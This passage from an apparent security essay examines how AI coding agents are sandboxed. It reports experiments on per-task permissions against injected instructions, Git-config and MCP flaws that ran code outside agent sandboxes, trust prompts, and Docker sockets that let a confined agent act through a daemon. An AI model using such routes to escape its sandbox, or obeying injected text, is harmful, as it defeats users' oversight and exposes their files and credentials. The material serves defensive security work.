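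Pillar recommends starting from deny-by-default and asking for explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes automation that runs outside the sandbox. This is clearly right for the operating system's features. But inside a project, someone still has to decide which files count as automation, so the forbidden list is needed again.

### Authority for one task at a time

A list of paths applies to every task, although most tasks need only a few files. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested CapScope, a harness that grants authority separately for each task. CapScope runs on the open-source coding agent Pi.

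Before the agent reads anything in the project, CapScope gives a language model the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into a set of permissions and freezes that set for the whole task, so text the agent reads later can't add to it.

The main agent then divides the work among sub-agents, and each receives only part of the ceiling. A permission is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is an effect (reading, writing or executing) and *φ* is a test on the details of a request, such as whether a path lies in the source folder. The permission covers any request that has effect *e* and passes *φ*. Delegation can narrow a permission but not widen it, so a sub-agent can receive (*e*, *φ*′) only if the ceiling contains some (*e*, *φ*) such that every request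 that passes *φ*′ also passes *φ*.

Suppose one sub-agent runs the tests and another repairs the code. If the test output contains an injected request to change a source file, the sub-agent that reads it may try to comply but has no permission to write, and the sub-agent that has permission hasn't read the output. A single list of writable files for the whole task can't separate the two sub-agents this way, because it has to include every file that any part of the task needs to write.

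This is close to the capabilities that Hardy came to prefer after the Tymshare incident, except that the model still names files by their paths and the harness looks up whether the request is allowed. Bouras and colleagues point out that the harness must also interpret paths and commands correctly, so here again two programs can read the same text differently.

Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug. They put an injected instruction in one of five places, such as the README or the test output, and compared four ways of granting authority. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 300 runs, 75 for each way of granting authority.

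| Authority | Injected action ran | Bug repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden paths and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One list per task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Under CapScope, the model still requested the injected action in 34 runs, so the low success rate is mostly due to the harness. All three successful attacks came through a file of project instructions for agents. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be wider than its subtask needs, and that injected text can influence how the main agent describes a subtask, which in turn affects the permissions the sub-agent gets.

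The forbidden list did almost nothing because it named familiar dangers, such as password files and destructive commands, while the injected actions were ordinary project work. The result shows that such a list is a poor defence against plausible edits, but it doesn't measure how well protecting paths keeps an agent away from Git hooks or editor tasks.

CapScope only slightly reduced the amount of work completed. In two of its seven failed runs, the prediction had left out permission to write the source code. In another two, the sub-agent that ran the tests found the right repair, but the main agent didn't pass the work to one that could write. The remaining three ran out of time although the tests passed. The extra time is a more serious drawback, though five runs that reached the 900-second limit inflate the mean, and the median was 208 seconds. Much of the delay may come from the model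 repeating requests that the harness had refused, which a user watching the session could stop.

The experiment tested only one model, Qwen3.5-flash, on repairs much smaller than most real projects need. Predicting the necessary files from their names will be harder for a large refactoring or a dependency change, because the agent often learns which files it needs as it works. I expect more refusals or broader permissions in those cases, and Bouras and colleagues expect more omissions and requests for approval.

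For the treasurer, the benefit depends on the task. To correct a wrong total on the accounts page, an agent might need to write only one source file, and none of the eight pairs would remain. To add a library that draws charts, it must write the manifest, so both of the manifest's pairs remain. CapScope can allow or refuse the write, but it doesn't track which programs later read the file. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit inside the agent's own session, where a permitted test command also runs whatever code the project contains, so they still recommend a sandbox.

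### Build files are both work and code

If the sandbox protects a path for the whole session, and the user grants no exceptions, the file there will have the same content at the end as at the start. This is true no matter what the model read or how an attacker steered it. It is also true for every program that might read the file, including programs missing from the inventory. No check on a file's content gives such a broad guarantee. But the guarantee covers only changes by the agent, so a hook that a stranger committed before the treasurer cloned the project will still be there.

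The guarantee is available only for files that the agent doesn't need to write. None of the five sandboxes in the comparison protects build files or package manifests by default, which is unsurprising because developers often ask agents to change those files. Zed's documentation warns that an agent may change a build file inside the sandbox and that the developer may then run the build from an ordinary terminal.

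In some languages the problem extends to the source code. Rust's procedural macros are pieces of a program that run while the compiler translates the rest. Zed warns that rust-analyzer, which checks Rust code as the developer types, runs these macros automatically and outside the sandbox. To protect every file the editor might run, a Rust developer would have to stop the agent from writing Rust.

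## Limit what programs may run from a project's files

An agent has to write some of the files that other programs run, but those programs don't have to act on them immediately. A program can wait until somebody approves the project, or leave a risky feature off until the user asks for it. Editors, Git, coding agents and package managers all have such controls. They differ mainly in what an approval applies to, which may be a whole folder, the owner of a file, a line of text or the name of a package. Anything the approval doesn't cover can change later without a new approval.

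### Trust prompts

Microsoft added a trust prompt to VS Code in 2021. When a developer first opens a folder, the editor asks whether they trust the people who wrote the files in it. If the developer says no, the folder opens in a restricted mode, where they can still read and edit files, but tasks don't run, some project settings have no effect and many extensions stay off. If the developer says yes, everything works, and VS Code saves the answer. Developers can also trust a parent folder, which covers every project inside it, including projects they download later.

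Coding agents adopted the idea more recently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) reports that Codex, up to version 0.23.0, loaded a project's settings without asking, and that those settings could contain commands. Codex and Claude Code now ask first.

The user's answer to a trust prompt applies to a location, so VS Code doesn't show the prompt again if a task file there changes the next day. The prompt therefore protects against whoever wrote the project before the developer opened it, but not against an agent that works there afterwards. The treasurer can't solve this by declining, because VS Code disables its own agents in untrusted folders. Once the treasurer has accepted the prompts, all eight pairs still need a control.

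Even for its original purpose, a trust prompt works only if the user sees the question before answering and the program acts on the answer. Until version 1.0.82, the prompt in xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, accepted keystrokes typed before the question appeared, according to xAI's *Changelog* (2026). Someone typing ahead could have trusted a folder without seeing the question. Before version 0.227.1 of Zed, a project's Git settings could make the program run commands even if the user had opened the folder as untrusted, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44465*.

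### Git's ownership and embedded-repository checks

Git gained two checks in 2022. The first, added in April, compares the project's owner with the person running Git, and Git stops if they differ. Git looks for a Git folder in the current folder and then in each folder above. Before this check, another user on a shared computer could place a Git folder higher up, and Git would use the settings in it.

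Users can list exceptions, but only in their own settings or the machine-wide settings. Git ignores exceptions in a project's settings, because otherwise whoever wrote those settings could exempt the project.

Files that an agent writes usually pass this check, as an unpacked archive does, because they belong to the user.

The second check concerns bare repositories, which hold Git's data without the usual working files. Servers often store projects this way. Somebody can also put a bare repository inside an ordinary project, where it looks like any other folder. Cloning the project also copies the bare repository and its settings. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, had a flaw involving an embedded repository until version 1.0.43 (OSV, *CVE-2026-45033*).

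In October 2022, Git 2.38 introduced an option to refuse such repositories unless the user names one explicitly. Four years later, the option is still off by default, according to grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*. grith, which sells a security tool for agents, tested the option with Git 2.43.0 and found that it blocked dangerous settings in an embedded repository, but not in an ordinary project that arrived with its own Git folder.

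The option controls where Git may find a repository, not what the repository's settings may do, so that result is not a fault in the option. Git's developers consider it a feature that settings can name programs to run. In 2022 they had no plans to change how Git treats such settings in a project's local configuration.

### Git settings that took effect before consent

Editors and agents run Git in the background to find out which branch the user is on and which files have changed. Git reads the project's local settings each time, and some of those settings specify programs for Git to run. If Git runs before the user answers the trust prompt, those programs can run without the user's approval.

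An ordinary clone can't cause this. The project has to arrive with Git's own folder inside, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. This makes an attack harder, but Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that web agencies usually receive a new client's old site this way.

Code editors had this problem before AI agents did. According to Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, VS Code before version 1.63.1 and JetBrains' editors before 2021.3.1 ran Git too early. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Microsoft fixed this by not running Git until the user trusted the folder. In March 2022, the researcher Justin Steven published a description of the problem and a list of other software that ran Git as soon as someone opened a folder.

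Coding agents later had the same problem. In September 2025 Anthropic fixed a flaw in which Claude Code built a startup command from a value in the project's Git settings before the user had accepted the trust prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) lists 1.0.105 as the fixed version. Version 2.0.34, released on 5 November, stopped Claude Code from checking the project's Git status before the prompt. But Nizry, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, found that version 2.0.50 still ran other Git commands before the prompt. Claude Code also acted on some of its own project settings before the prompt. Anthropic had fixed both problems by 16 December, in version 2.0.71.

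The startup behaviour was back by June 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the security company Manifold Security found it in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June, and Anthropic fixed it again by version 2.1.196. grith says the patch came three days after the report. paddo read the release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and none mentioned Git or the trust prompt, so users would not have learned about either fix from them.

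On 1 September, Manifold published eight findings in seven agents under the name GitSpawn. Four were unpatched at publication. In each case, the project's Git settings could make the agent's own software start a program outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions and without an approval request.

OpenAI published three records about Codex on the same day and credited three other research groups. In OpenCVE's listings, *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers a helper program that Git uses to find changed files, *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers hooks, and *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers content filters. Different people could easily find the flaws. According to paddo, vendors closed five of Manifold's reports as duplicates.

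The status of some of the four open findings has changed since. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* records a fix in that agent's source code, so Hermes Agent users should check that their copy includes it. It is less clear whether Grok Build has been fixed. xAI's notes for versions 1.0.82 to 1.0.92, the last from 19 November, don't mention a fix, though xAI could have made one earlier or without noting it.

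| Agent | Status on 1 September 2026 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first finding | Fixed in 2.1.196 | paddo found it closed in 2.1.259 |
| Claude Code, second finding | Unpatched | Still unresolved nine days later, according to Digital Matters |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 and in the desktop versions | – |
| Cursor | Fixed | – |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | – |
| Hermes Agent | Unpatched | Fixed in the source code |
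| Qwen Code | Unpatched | – |
| Grok Build | Unpatched | No fix in the notes for 1.0.82 to 1.0.92 |

A product can fix the flaw by not running Git until the user trusts the folder, as VS Code does, or by overriding the dangerous settings whenever it runs Git, which is how paddo describes Anthropic's approach. paddo considers overriding weaker, because every new feature that runs Git needs the same overrides and a programmer can forget to add them. The overrides also have to cover many settings. OSV counts more than 15 that can name a command, besides the best-known one, and the product has to override any new ones that Git adds.

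grith is more favourable. It found such overrides inside three versions of Claude Code from September, starting with 2.1.263, and concluded that Claude Code applies them on every Git call. That goes further than the evidence, since finding an override in a program doesn't establish that every call uses it.

Overriding the settings, though, keeps working for the whole session, an advantage that matters in judging a sandbox and that paddo's comparison leaves out. Holding Git back helps only until the user says yes. After that, Git applies whatever the settings contain, including anything an agent has written there since. A product can use both methods, but neither has any effect when the treasurer runs Git from an ordinary terminal, so the sandbox still has to keep the agent from changing Git's local settings.

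### Approving one hook at a time

A trust prompt asks one question about everything in a folder. Codex now asks a second question about agent hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) traces how OpenAI built this up over three versions:

- Version 0.122.0 stopped Codex from loading hooks from untrusted projects.
- Version 0.129.0 made Codex skip each hook until the user had reviewed its definition.
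- Version 0.131.0 added a screen at startup where the user does the reviewing.

Codex checks whether a hook's definition has changed by comparing hashes, which are short values computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash. If the hash of the hook's current definition differs from the hash of the one the user approved, Codex skips the hook and asks the user again. The review doesn't apply to hooks in managed configuration, which an organisation's administrators control.

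This is much more precise than trusting a folder, because the approval lapses when the text changes. But the text is usually short and often only names a script to run. Datadog Security Labs notes that the hash doesn't cover the contents of scripts, programs or other files that the definition refers to.

An approval of the hook remains valid during the agent's session only if the review covered every file that the agent can write and whose content affects what the hook does.

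Suppose the treasurer approves a hook that runs a script after every edit to check that the accounts still add up. The script loads a second file of helper functions, and the computer's own copy of Python runs both. *D* contains the hook's definition, the script, the helper file and Python. The agent may be able to write the first three, but the hash covers only the hook's definition, so a changed script or helper file would run under the old approval.

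Codex's sandbox already keeps the agent from changing the folder that holds Codex's project settings, so the agent normally can't edit a hook definition there. The hash is more useful when a new definition comes from somebody else, for example when the treasurer downloads a colleague's changes. To protect against the agent, the treasurer could move the script and its helper file to a folder outside the workspace, which would make *D* ∩ *W* empty. Moving the files doesn't work for a hook that runs the project's tests, because writing tests is part of the agent's job.

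A project can also start programs without using hooks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to other tools. An MCP server provides those tools, and a local one is a program that the harness starts on the user's machine. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex started the local servers defined by a trusted project before the user had typed anything, without the second review that hooks get. A user who has approved each hook in Codex may therefore wrongly believe they have seen everything that will run. Claude Code has no equivalent review even for hooks.

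### Package managers that leave install scripts off

pnpm's rule that a dependency's install scripts run only if the developer has approved the package became the default in version 10, in January 2025. Two other tools that install JavaScript packages, Bun and Deno, also leave most dependencies' scripts off, although Bun makes an exception for a list of popular packages. npm users can turn install scripts off with a setting, and should check what their version does by default. Cargo, in contrast, runs build scripts without asking.

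In pnpm, an approval normally applies to a package's name, so it also covers later releases. This matters in practice because agents may install the newest release. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, 17 of the npm runs without their version checker declared the expected package, and all 17 used its latest release. The agents found it by running npm commands that look up the newest version. Up-to-date packages usually have fewer known flaws, but an approval given months earlier may apply to a newly published script.

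Leaving install scripts off is especially helpful when an agent invents a package name. Sharma and colleagues warn that an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it. Nobody will have approved the package, so pnpm won't run its install script. Its ordinary code will still run once the project uses it, but the delay may give somebody time to notice, and the code may first run in the agent's tests, inside the sandbox.

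Unlike Git, the package managers store approvals in the project, so that a whole team can share them. pnpm keeps its list in a separate settings file, and Bun keeps its list in the package manifest. An agent that can write to those files can approve a package itself. A sandbox could protect pnpm's settings file with little disruption to the agent's work, but it can't protect Bun's list without also stopping the agent from adding dependencies. In both cases the change appears in a diff, but the treasurer might install the packages before reading it.

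These defaults also apply only to dependencies. Both pnpm and Bun still run the install scripts in the project's own manifest, on the assumption that developers trust their own projects. The manifest and the package manager therefore stay on the treasurer's list as a pair.

### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, an analysis of four terminal agents. It found that all four started the MCP servers that a project defined once the user accepted the trust prompt. The prompt's default answer was yes in every case, so the user only had to press Enter.

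| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists each server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat the issue as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, and anything that runs afterwards is working as intended. Adversa AI doesn't dispute this boundary, but objects that users can't give informed consent if the prompt doesn't tell them what will run.

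The prompt does say that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". But a user could reasonably take that to mean the agent may run things in this folder when the work requires it. They would not expect another program to start immediately, outside the sandbox, with access to all their files.

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and let users trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. Anthropic removed both the warning and the choice. Claude Code still shows a separate red warning, with "No, exit" as the default, when a project tries to turn off permission requests. Adversa AI argues that MCP servers deserve at least the same treatment, because they start without the model doing anything.

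Adversa is right about the prompt, and Anthropic could meet much of the objection by restoring what it removed. Listing the servers, as Gemini CLI does, would also help, though less than it might seem, because a server's name doesn't determine what the program will do, as with the page builder's formatter. But the treasurer would at least notice that a small web page for a sports club would start three programs.

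Even a better trust prompt couldn't describe files that don't exist yet. If trusting a folder means accepting its whole configuration, the treasurer who trusted the project on Monday has also accepted whatever the agent adds on Friday. That rule may work when colleagues write the configuration, but it is a poor one when a model that follows injected text can write it. It also makes the sandbox's protected paths much more important.

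Claude Code skips the consent prompt in automated runs, so there may be no consent. Adversa AI advises teams that run the agent on a CI server to use it only on changes somebody has already reviewed, and to keep publishing passwords off that server.

Datadog Security Labs recommends that developers treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without passwords or keys. Datadog has a commercial interest because it sells a tool for monitoring agents, but developers can follow the advice without buying one. The comparison to a setup script also describes what the prompts do better than the word "trust", which encourages people to think about who wrote a project instead of its files.

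Vendors disagree about whether running a project's command before the trust prompt is a flaw. In July 2026 Manifold reported that Cursor's command-line agent ran a setup file from a cloned project before asking whether the user trusted it. Cursor moved the command behind the prompt within three days, then closed the report as "informative", meaning it had no security impact. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, one of Cursor's reasons was that the user first has to clone or open a project controlled by an attacker. Manifold replied that cloning projects is what the product is for. Cursor's reason is weak, because a trust prompt exists for users who have opened a project they can't vouch for. OpenAI published numbered records for similar behaviour in Codex, which at least let users find out whether they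 needed to update.

### How often users approve

Agents also ask users to approve single actions, such as running a command or connecting to the internet. Claude Code originally asked before every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic says users approved roughly 93% of these requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*.

Anthropic's 93% approval figure shows how tedious it is to review requests. Users refused about one request in 14, so a reviewer has to stay alert through many acceptable requests to catch one that isn't. The figure doesn't prove that users approve without reading, because it doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

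Careful reading doesn't help either if an attacker has deceived the user. In an Anthropic test, an employee fell for a phishing message and gave Claude Code a plausible instruction that involved fetching cloud credentials and sending them elsewhere. Claude carried out the instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee to confirm would probably have helped little, because they had made the request themselves.

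Anthropic later added the sandbox, which lets commands write in the workspace without a permission prompt and blocks network access by default. InfoQ reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. In November 2026 Anthropic also added a setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt and lets the agent continue its turn. This suits unattended work, where a prompt might go unanswered for hours.

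The 84% measures interruptions, not attacks prevented. Fewer interruptions are a real gain because users can give more attention to the requests that remain. But some of the prompts that disappeared were about writing files in the workspace. Under the old system, the agent needed the treasurer's approval to change a build file. With the sandbox on, the agent can change that file without a prompt, and the treasurer may run it an hour later from an ordinary terminal.

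## Run the reading programs under the same confinement

The treasurer can also leave the files writable, let programs run whatever the files name, and confine those programs as tightly as the agent. If a program can do only what the agent can already do, the agent gains nothing by writing a file for it to act on. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the agent's own policy where possible.

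With this control, nobody has to know which files a program acts on or how it parses them. When Git began to accept hooks in its settings, inventories and checks needed updating, but a copy of Git inside the boundary did not. The treasurer still has to know about every program, because any program left outside the boundary keeps all its authority.

A separate sandbox for each program may not be enough. Suppose the treasurer's agent has no internet access, but the package manager runs in its own sandbox that does. The agent can write the manifest, so it can make the package manager run code with internet access. The treasurer could satisfy *P* ⊆ *A* by giving the agent internet access too, but that makes the agent more dangerous. A single boundary around several programs has to permit whatever any of them needs.

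OpenAI avoids part of this problem in the hosted version of Codex by splitting the work into two phases. A setup phase installs dependencies, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the internet before the agent starts. The setup programs have already finished by then, so they can't act on anything this agent writes. But if the developer accepts the agent's changes to the manifest, the setup for a later task may install the new packages with network access.

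### What Claude Code's shell sandbox leaves outside

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands that Claude issues and every process those commands start. Anthropic lists what runs outside it:

- The built-in tools that read and edit files and fetch web pages.
- Command hooks and local MCP servers.
- Language servers, which analyse source code, and background monitors that come with plugins.
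- Small helper commands, such as the one that fills in the status line.

The built-in tools run inside the Claude Code program and don't start arbitrary code, so they matter less as readers outside the sandbox. But they make the sandbox's limits easy to misjudge, because a rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the tool that reads files, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages.

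Everything else on the list runs with the user's full access. In the treasurer's table, these programs are all part of the harness. One language server, rust-analyzer, runs a project's macros, but language servers are easy to overlook because they seem only to read code.

The sandbox may also be missing when the user thinks it is on. It doesn't support native Windows, and on Linux it needs extra packages. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Users and administrators can set Claude Code to exit instead, and anyone who relies on the sandbox should.

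The sandbox adds little delay, but some tools don't work in it, including Docker, the most widely used program for running containers. On macOS, some tools written in Go can't verify secure connections inside the sandbox. Each tool that users exempt to get it working becomes another program that reads files without confinement.

Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk by default, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to hide, so users have to name them. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder in place of a credential. A proxy outside the sandbox then inserts the real value into requests to chosen sites, so the command can use the credential without being able to copy it. On macOS, placeholders don't work for credentials stored in files, so Claude Code blocks those files completely.

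### Four places to draw the boundary

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the shell sandbox with several wider boundaries. Anthropic's sandbox runtime puts the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers under the same limits as shell commands. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, processes and network, but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic also offers cloud sessions, which run in virtual machines that it hosts.

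For work without permission prompts, Anthropic tells users to choose one of these wider boundaries, because the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient.

A stronger boundary doesn't necessarily confine more programs. The table shows four arrangements for the treasurer's project, assuming no other controls. In the third, the container has its own copies of the development tools, but the treasurer keeps working on the laptop.

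| Inside the boundary | Outside readers left | Pairs left | Speed and convenience | Credentials the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands only | Git, editor, package manager, spreadsheet program, harness | 8 | Little delay, but some tools fail | Those in any file the user hasn't hidden |
| The whole agent process | Git, editor, package manager, spreadsheet program | 7 | Little delay, but the user has to list folders and domains | The agent's own login, and those in any file the policy lets it read |
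| A container with the agent and its tools | Git, editor, package manager, spreadsheet program | 7 | Somebody has to build and maintain the container | The agent's own login, and any others placed in the container |
| A virtual machine or hosted environment that also holds the editor and build tools | Spreadsheet program | 1 | Slower to start, and the treasurer has to work inside it | Few, if a proxy outside holds the real ones |

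The harness accounts for one of the eight pairs, so confining the whole agent process leaves the other seven. The harness stays confined only if the treasurer starts it through the runtime every time. Replacing the runtime with a container can hide more of the laptop's files from the agent, but the same four programs still read what the agent writes.

Most of the improvement comes from moving the editor into the container. Even if the treasurer ran Git in the container's terminal, an editor left on the laptop would still run Git on the laptop in the background. Moving the editor, Git and the package manager into the container eliminates six more pairs.

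A dev container can come close to this without a virtual machine. VS Code builds the container from a description in the project, then runs terminals, tasks and most extensions inside it while keeping the editor window on the laptop. The description needs protection because a program on the laptop reads it whenever it rebuilds the container. Docker's sandboxes have a similar file that can list commands to run on the host, and Docker shows the user those commands and asks for approval before running them.

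The main weakness of containers is that code running inside them can read the credentials stored there. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a dev container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's login. OpenAI therefore recommends this setup only for trusted projects, which excludes many of the cases where people most want confinement. OpenAI gives developers who connect their own environments to its agent service a key that can only make that connection. Code the agent writes can read this key, so OpenAI tells developers to keep their main key elsewhere.

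### Anthropic's hosted, desktop and command-line products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company draws the boundary differently for each of its three main agent products. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, with temporary files for each session. That code can't reach the user's own files, which also limits what Claude can do there.

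Claude Code runs on the user's machine because a coding agent needs the project and its tools. For protection, it originally relied on developers to understand the shell commands they approved. Many users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave it a virtual machine. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder, and the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain.

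At first Cowork's harness also ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could exempt a command from the limits, whether because of injected text or a careless approval. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the harness out. It also moved out the local MCP servers, which were hard to audit inside the machine and could break when it was updated. Some of them also needed a database or another program on the user's computer.

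Anthropic says that moving the harness had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. This is fair for Claude's commands, but the harness now runs outside the virtual machine, so any workspace file that the harness reads and acts on needs a control again.

Another drawback of Cowork's isolation is that the security software companies use to monitor programs on their computers can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

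A virtual machine also doesn't control what its permitted connections carry. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers, and its network filter checked only the destination. Someone outside the company found that a malicious file in the workspace could therefore get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

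Anthropic reports that standard components, such as the virtual machine software and the kernel's filters, held up across its products, while flaws appeared in the parts it had built around them. This is a company's account of its own incidents, but it is a good reason to examine the openings in a boundary before adopting a stronger one.

### When a local service has more authority than the agent

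A daemon is a program that runs in the background and does work for other programs. When a developer types a command to start a Docker container, the command sends a request to Docker's daemon through a socket, which is a local channel between programs. The daemon then starts the container.

The Docker daemon normally runs as root, the account with authority over the whole machine. It can share any folder on the host with a container and let the container change the files there without restriction. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users should control the daemon.

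A sandboxed agent that can reach the socket can therefore use the daemon's authority. The sandbox still blocks the agent's own writes outside the workspace, but the daemon runs outside the sandbox and can make those writes for the agent. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, but here most of the disk is at risk instead of one billing file. Protecting files in the workspace doesn't prevent this, because the agent can send the daemon a request without writing a file.

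Cohen and colleagues found this exposure in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), the Cursor flaw affected Macs with Docker Desktop and a tool for dev containers installed. An agent in Cursor's sandbox could read and change the user's home folder and run commands as the user, without another permission prompt.

Cursor fixed its flaw, but the response for Codex was that the exposure was not a bug. Codex has an optional network filter, off by default, that blocks local sockets unless the user lists them.

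Anthropic warns that letting Docker's socket through Claude Code's sandbox effectively gives access to the host. On Linux, blocking such sockets requires an optional component that the user may have to install. ai-jail, an independent sandbox tool, used to allow access to the Docker daemon by default. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) announced in July that users now have to turn this access on and will see a warning.

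The response on Codex has some merit, because the user installed Docker and gave their own account control of it, and Codex runs under that account. But a sandbox is meant to keep the agent from using authority that the user's account has. A user who reads that the agent can write only in the workspace would not expect an exception for computers with Docker installed.

Other services can cause the same problem. Cohen and colleagues mention build daemons, emulators and local databases. On macOS, one application can send commands to another. Claude Code's sandbox blocks this by default, because a sandboxed command could otherwise start applications outside the sandbox.

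An agent that builds containers still needs a daemon. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes the company's product for agents, which gives each agent a small virtual machine with a private daemon, so containers the agent starts stay inside that machine. Docker says these machines start in seconds. They use more resources, though, and according to Docker's *Architecture*, each one stores its own copy of the images from which containers start.

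Local MCP servers run on the host even in this design. If one of them starts a container, it uses the host's daemon. Docker tells users to treat these servers as trusted, so each one belongs on the treasurer's list of outside readers.

### A shared folder reconnects the virtual machine

When a developer starts a Docker sandbox from a project folder, the sandbox's virtual machine mounts that folder directly by default. The agent and the laptop use the same files, so the agent's edits appear on the laptop immediately. Developers can watch the work in their own editor, and error messages refer to paths that exist on the laptop.

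But the treasurer's Git, editor, package manager and spreadsheet program can also read those edits immediately, just as they could without a virtual machine. Seven pairs still need a control, as many as with the sandbox runtime. The virtual machine protects most files outside the project, but Docker documents an exception for hard links, which give one file several names. If a file in the project has another name elsewhere on the disk, the agent's changes to it appear under both names.

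Claude Cowork offers a mount that lets Claude write files but not delete them. This helps prevent lost work, but it doesn't stop a program outside the sandbox from acting on a file that Claude has added or changed.

The alternative is to give the agent a separate copy. In Docker's clone mode, the virtual machine can read the treasurer's project but can't write to it. The agent works on a private clone inside the machine, and the treasurer fetches its commits through Git. Fetching adds the commits to Git's database, but the files in the treasurer's folder don't change until the treasurer merges the agent's branch or switches to it.

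A fetch doesn't copy the clone's local Git settings or any files that Git ignores, so the agent's versions of the settings file and the Python interpreter stay in the virtual machine. After a merge, five pairs still need a control: the attributes file with Git, the manifest with both the package manager and the editor, the task file with the editor, and the spreadsheet with its program. Clone mode is especially useful to someone who reviews the agent's work, because the two pairs it removes involve the files that a diff would not have shown.

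A separate branch doesn't have the same effect. Docker used to offer a mode that put the agent's work on its own branch but left the full project mounted. Docker described this as a convenience, not a security boundary, and replaced it with clone mode in May 2026.

Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* compares four ways to give an agent a project.

| Where the agent works | When its edits reach the laptop | Can the agent use Git? | Main drawback |
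|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | Immediately | Yes | Outside readers can act on every edit |
| Mounted worktree | Immediately, in a separate folder | No | The developer has to make the commits |
| Private clone | When the developer merges or switches to a fetched branch | Yes | The developer can't watch edits in their usual editor |
| No mount | When the developer pulls the work from a Git server | Yes | The agent has to push its work to a server |

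Clone mode prevents the agent from changing the original project, but the virtual machine can still read everything in the project folder, including ignored files, where developers often keep passwords. Without a mount, the agent sees only what it downloads, but deleting the sandbox also deletes any unpushed work.

Pushing work to a server usually requires credentials. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issue more limited credentials for use inside. Docker's sandboxes can forward requests to the user's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs data with them. The keys stay on the laptop, but any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to log in or sign data. The SSH agent is therefore another local service that can act for a confined program, although it can do much less than Docker's daemon.

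Shared folders can also connect one sandbox to another. Docker lets agents share a store of skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts. If an agent in one sandbox can write to the store, it can change a script that an agent in another sandbox later runs.

Docker suggests using no mount as developers give agents more responsibility. The agent can then build and run the project inside the virtual machine, and the developer can view the result in a browser on the laptop. The treasurer could check the club's web page this way without running the project's build tools on the laptop. The spreadsheet is harder to keep in the virtual machine, because other members of the club will probably want a copy.

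## Review and release files after the agent has finished

In clone mode, nothing the agent writes can run on the treasurer's laptop until the treasurer fetches and merges it. But the treasurer has to take the web page and spreadsheet they asked for out of the sandbox to use them. When someone then installs the packages, opens the spreadsheet or publishes the page, programs outside the sandbox act on the agent's files. The sandbox limits the processes running inside it, so it can't restrict what those programs do.

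### A release procedure

Published guidance supports most of the following procedure:

1. Before the session, commit all existing work.
2. Afterwards, fetch the agent's branch without merging it, and compare it with the main branch.
3. Inspect the files that can make other programs run code, including those that a diff omits.
4. Build and try the result in a disposable environment that holds no passwords.
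5. Merge the branch, and only then build, open or deploy the project as usual.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* recommends committing before the agent starts so that the developer has a clean baseline. Without that commit, the diff mixes the agent's changes with the treasurer's own unfinished edits.

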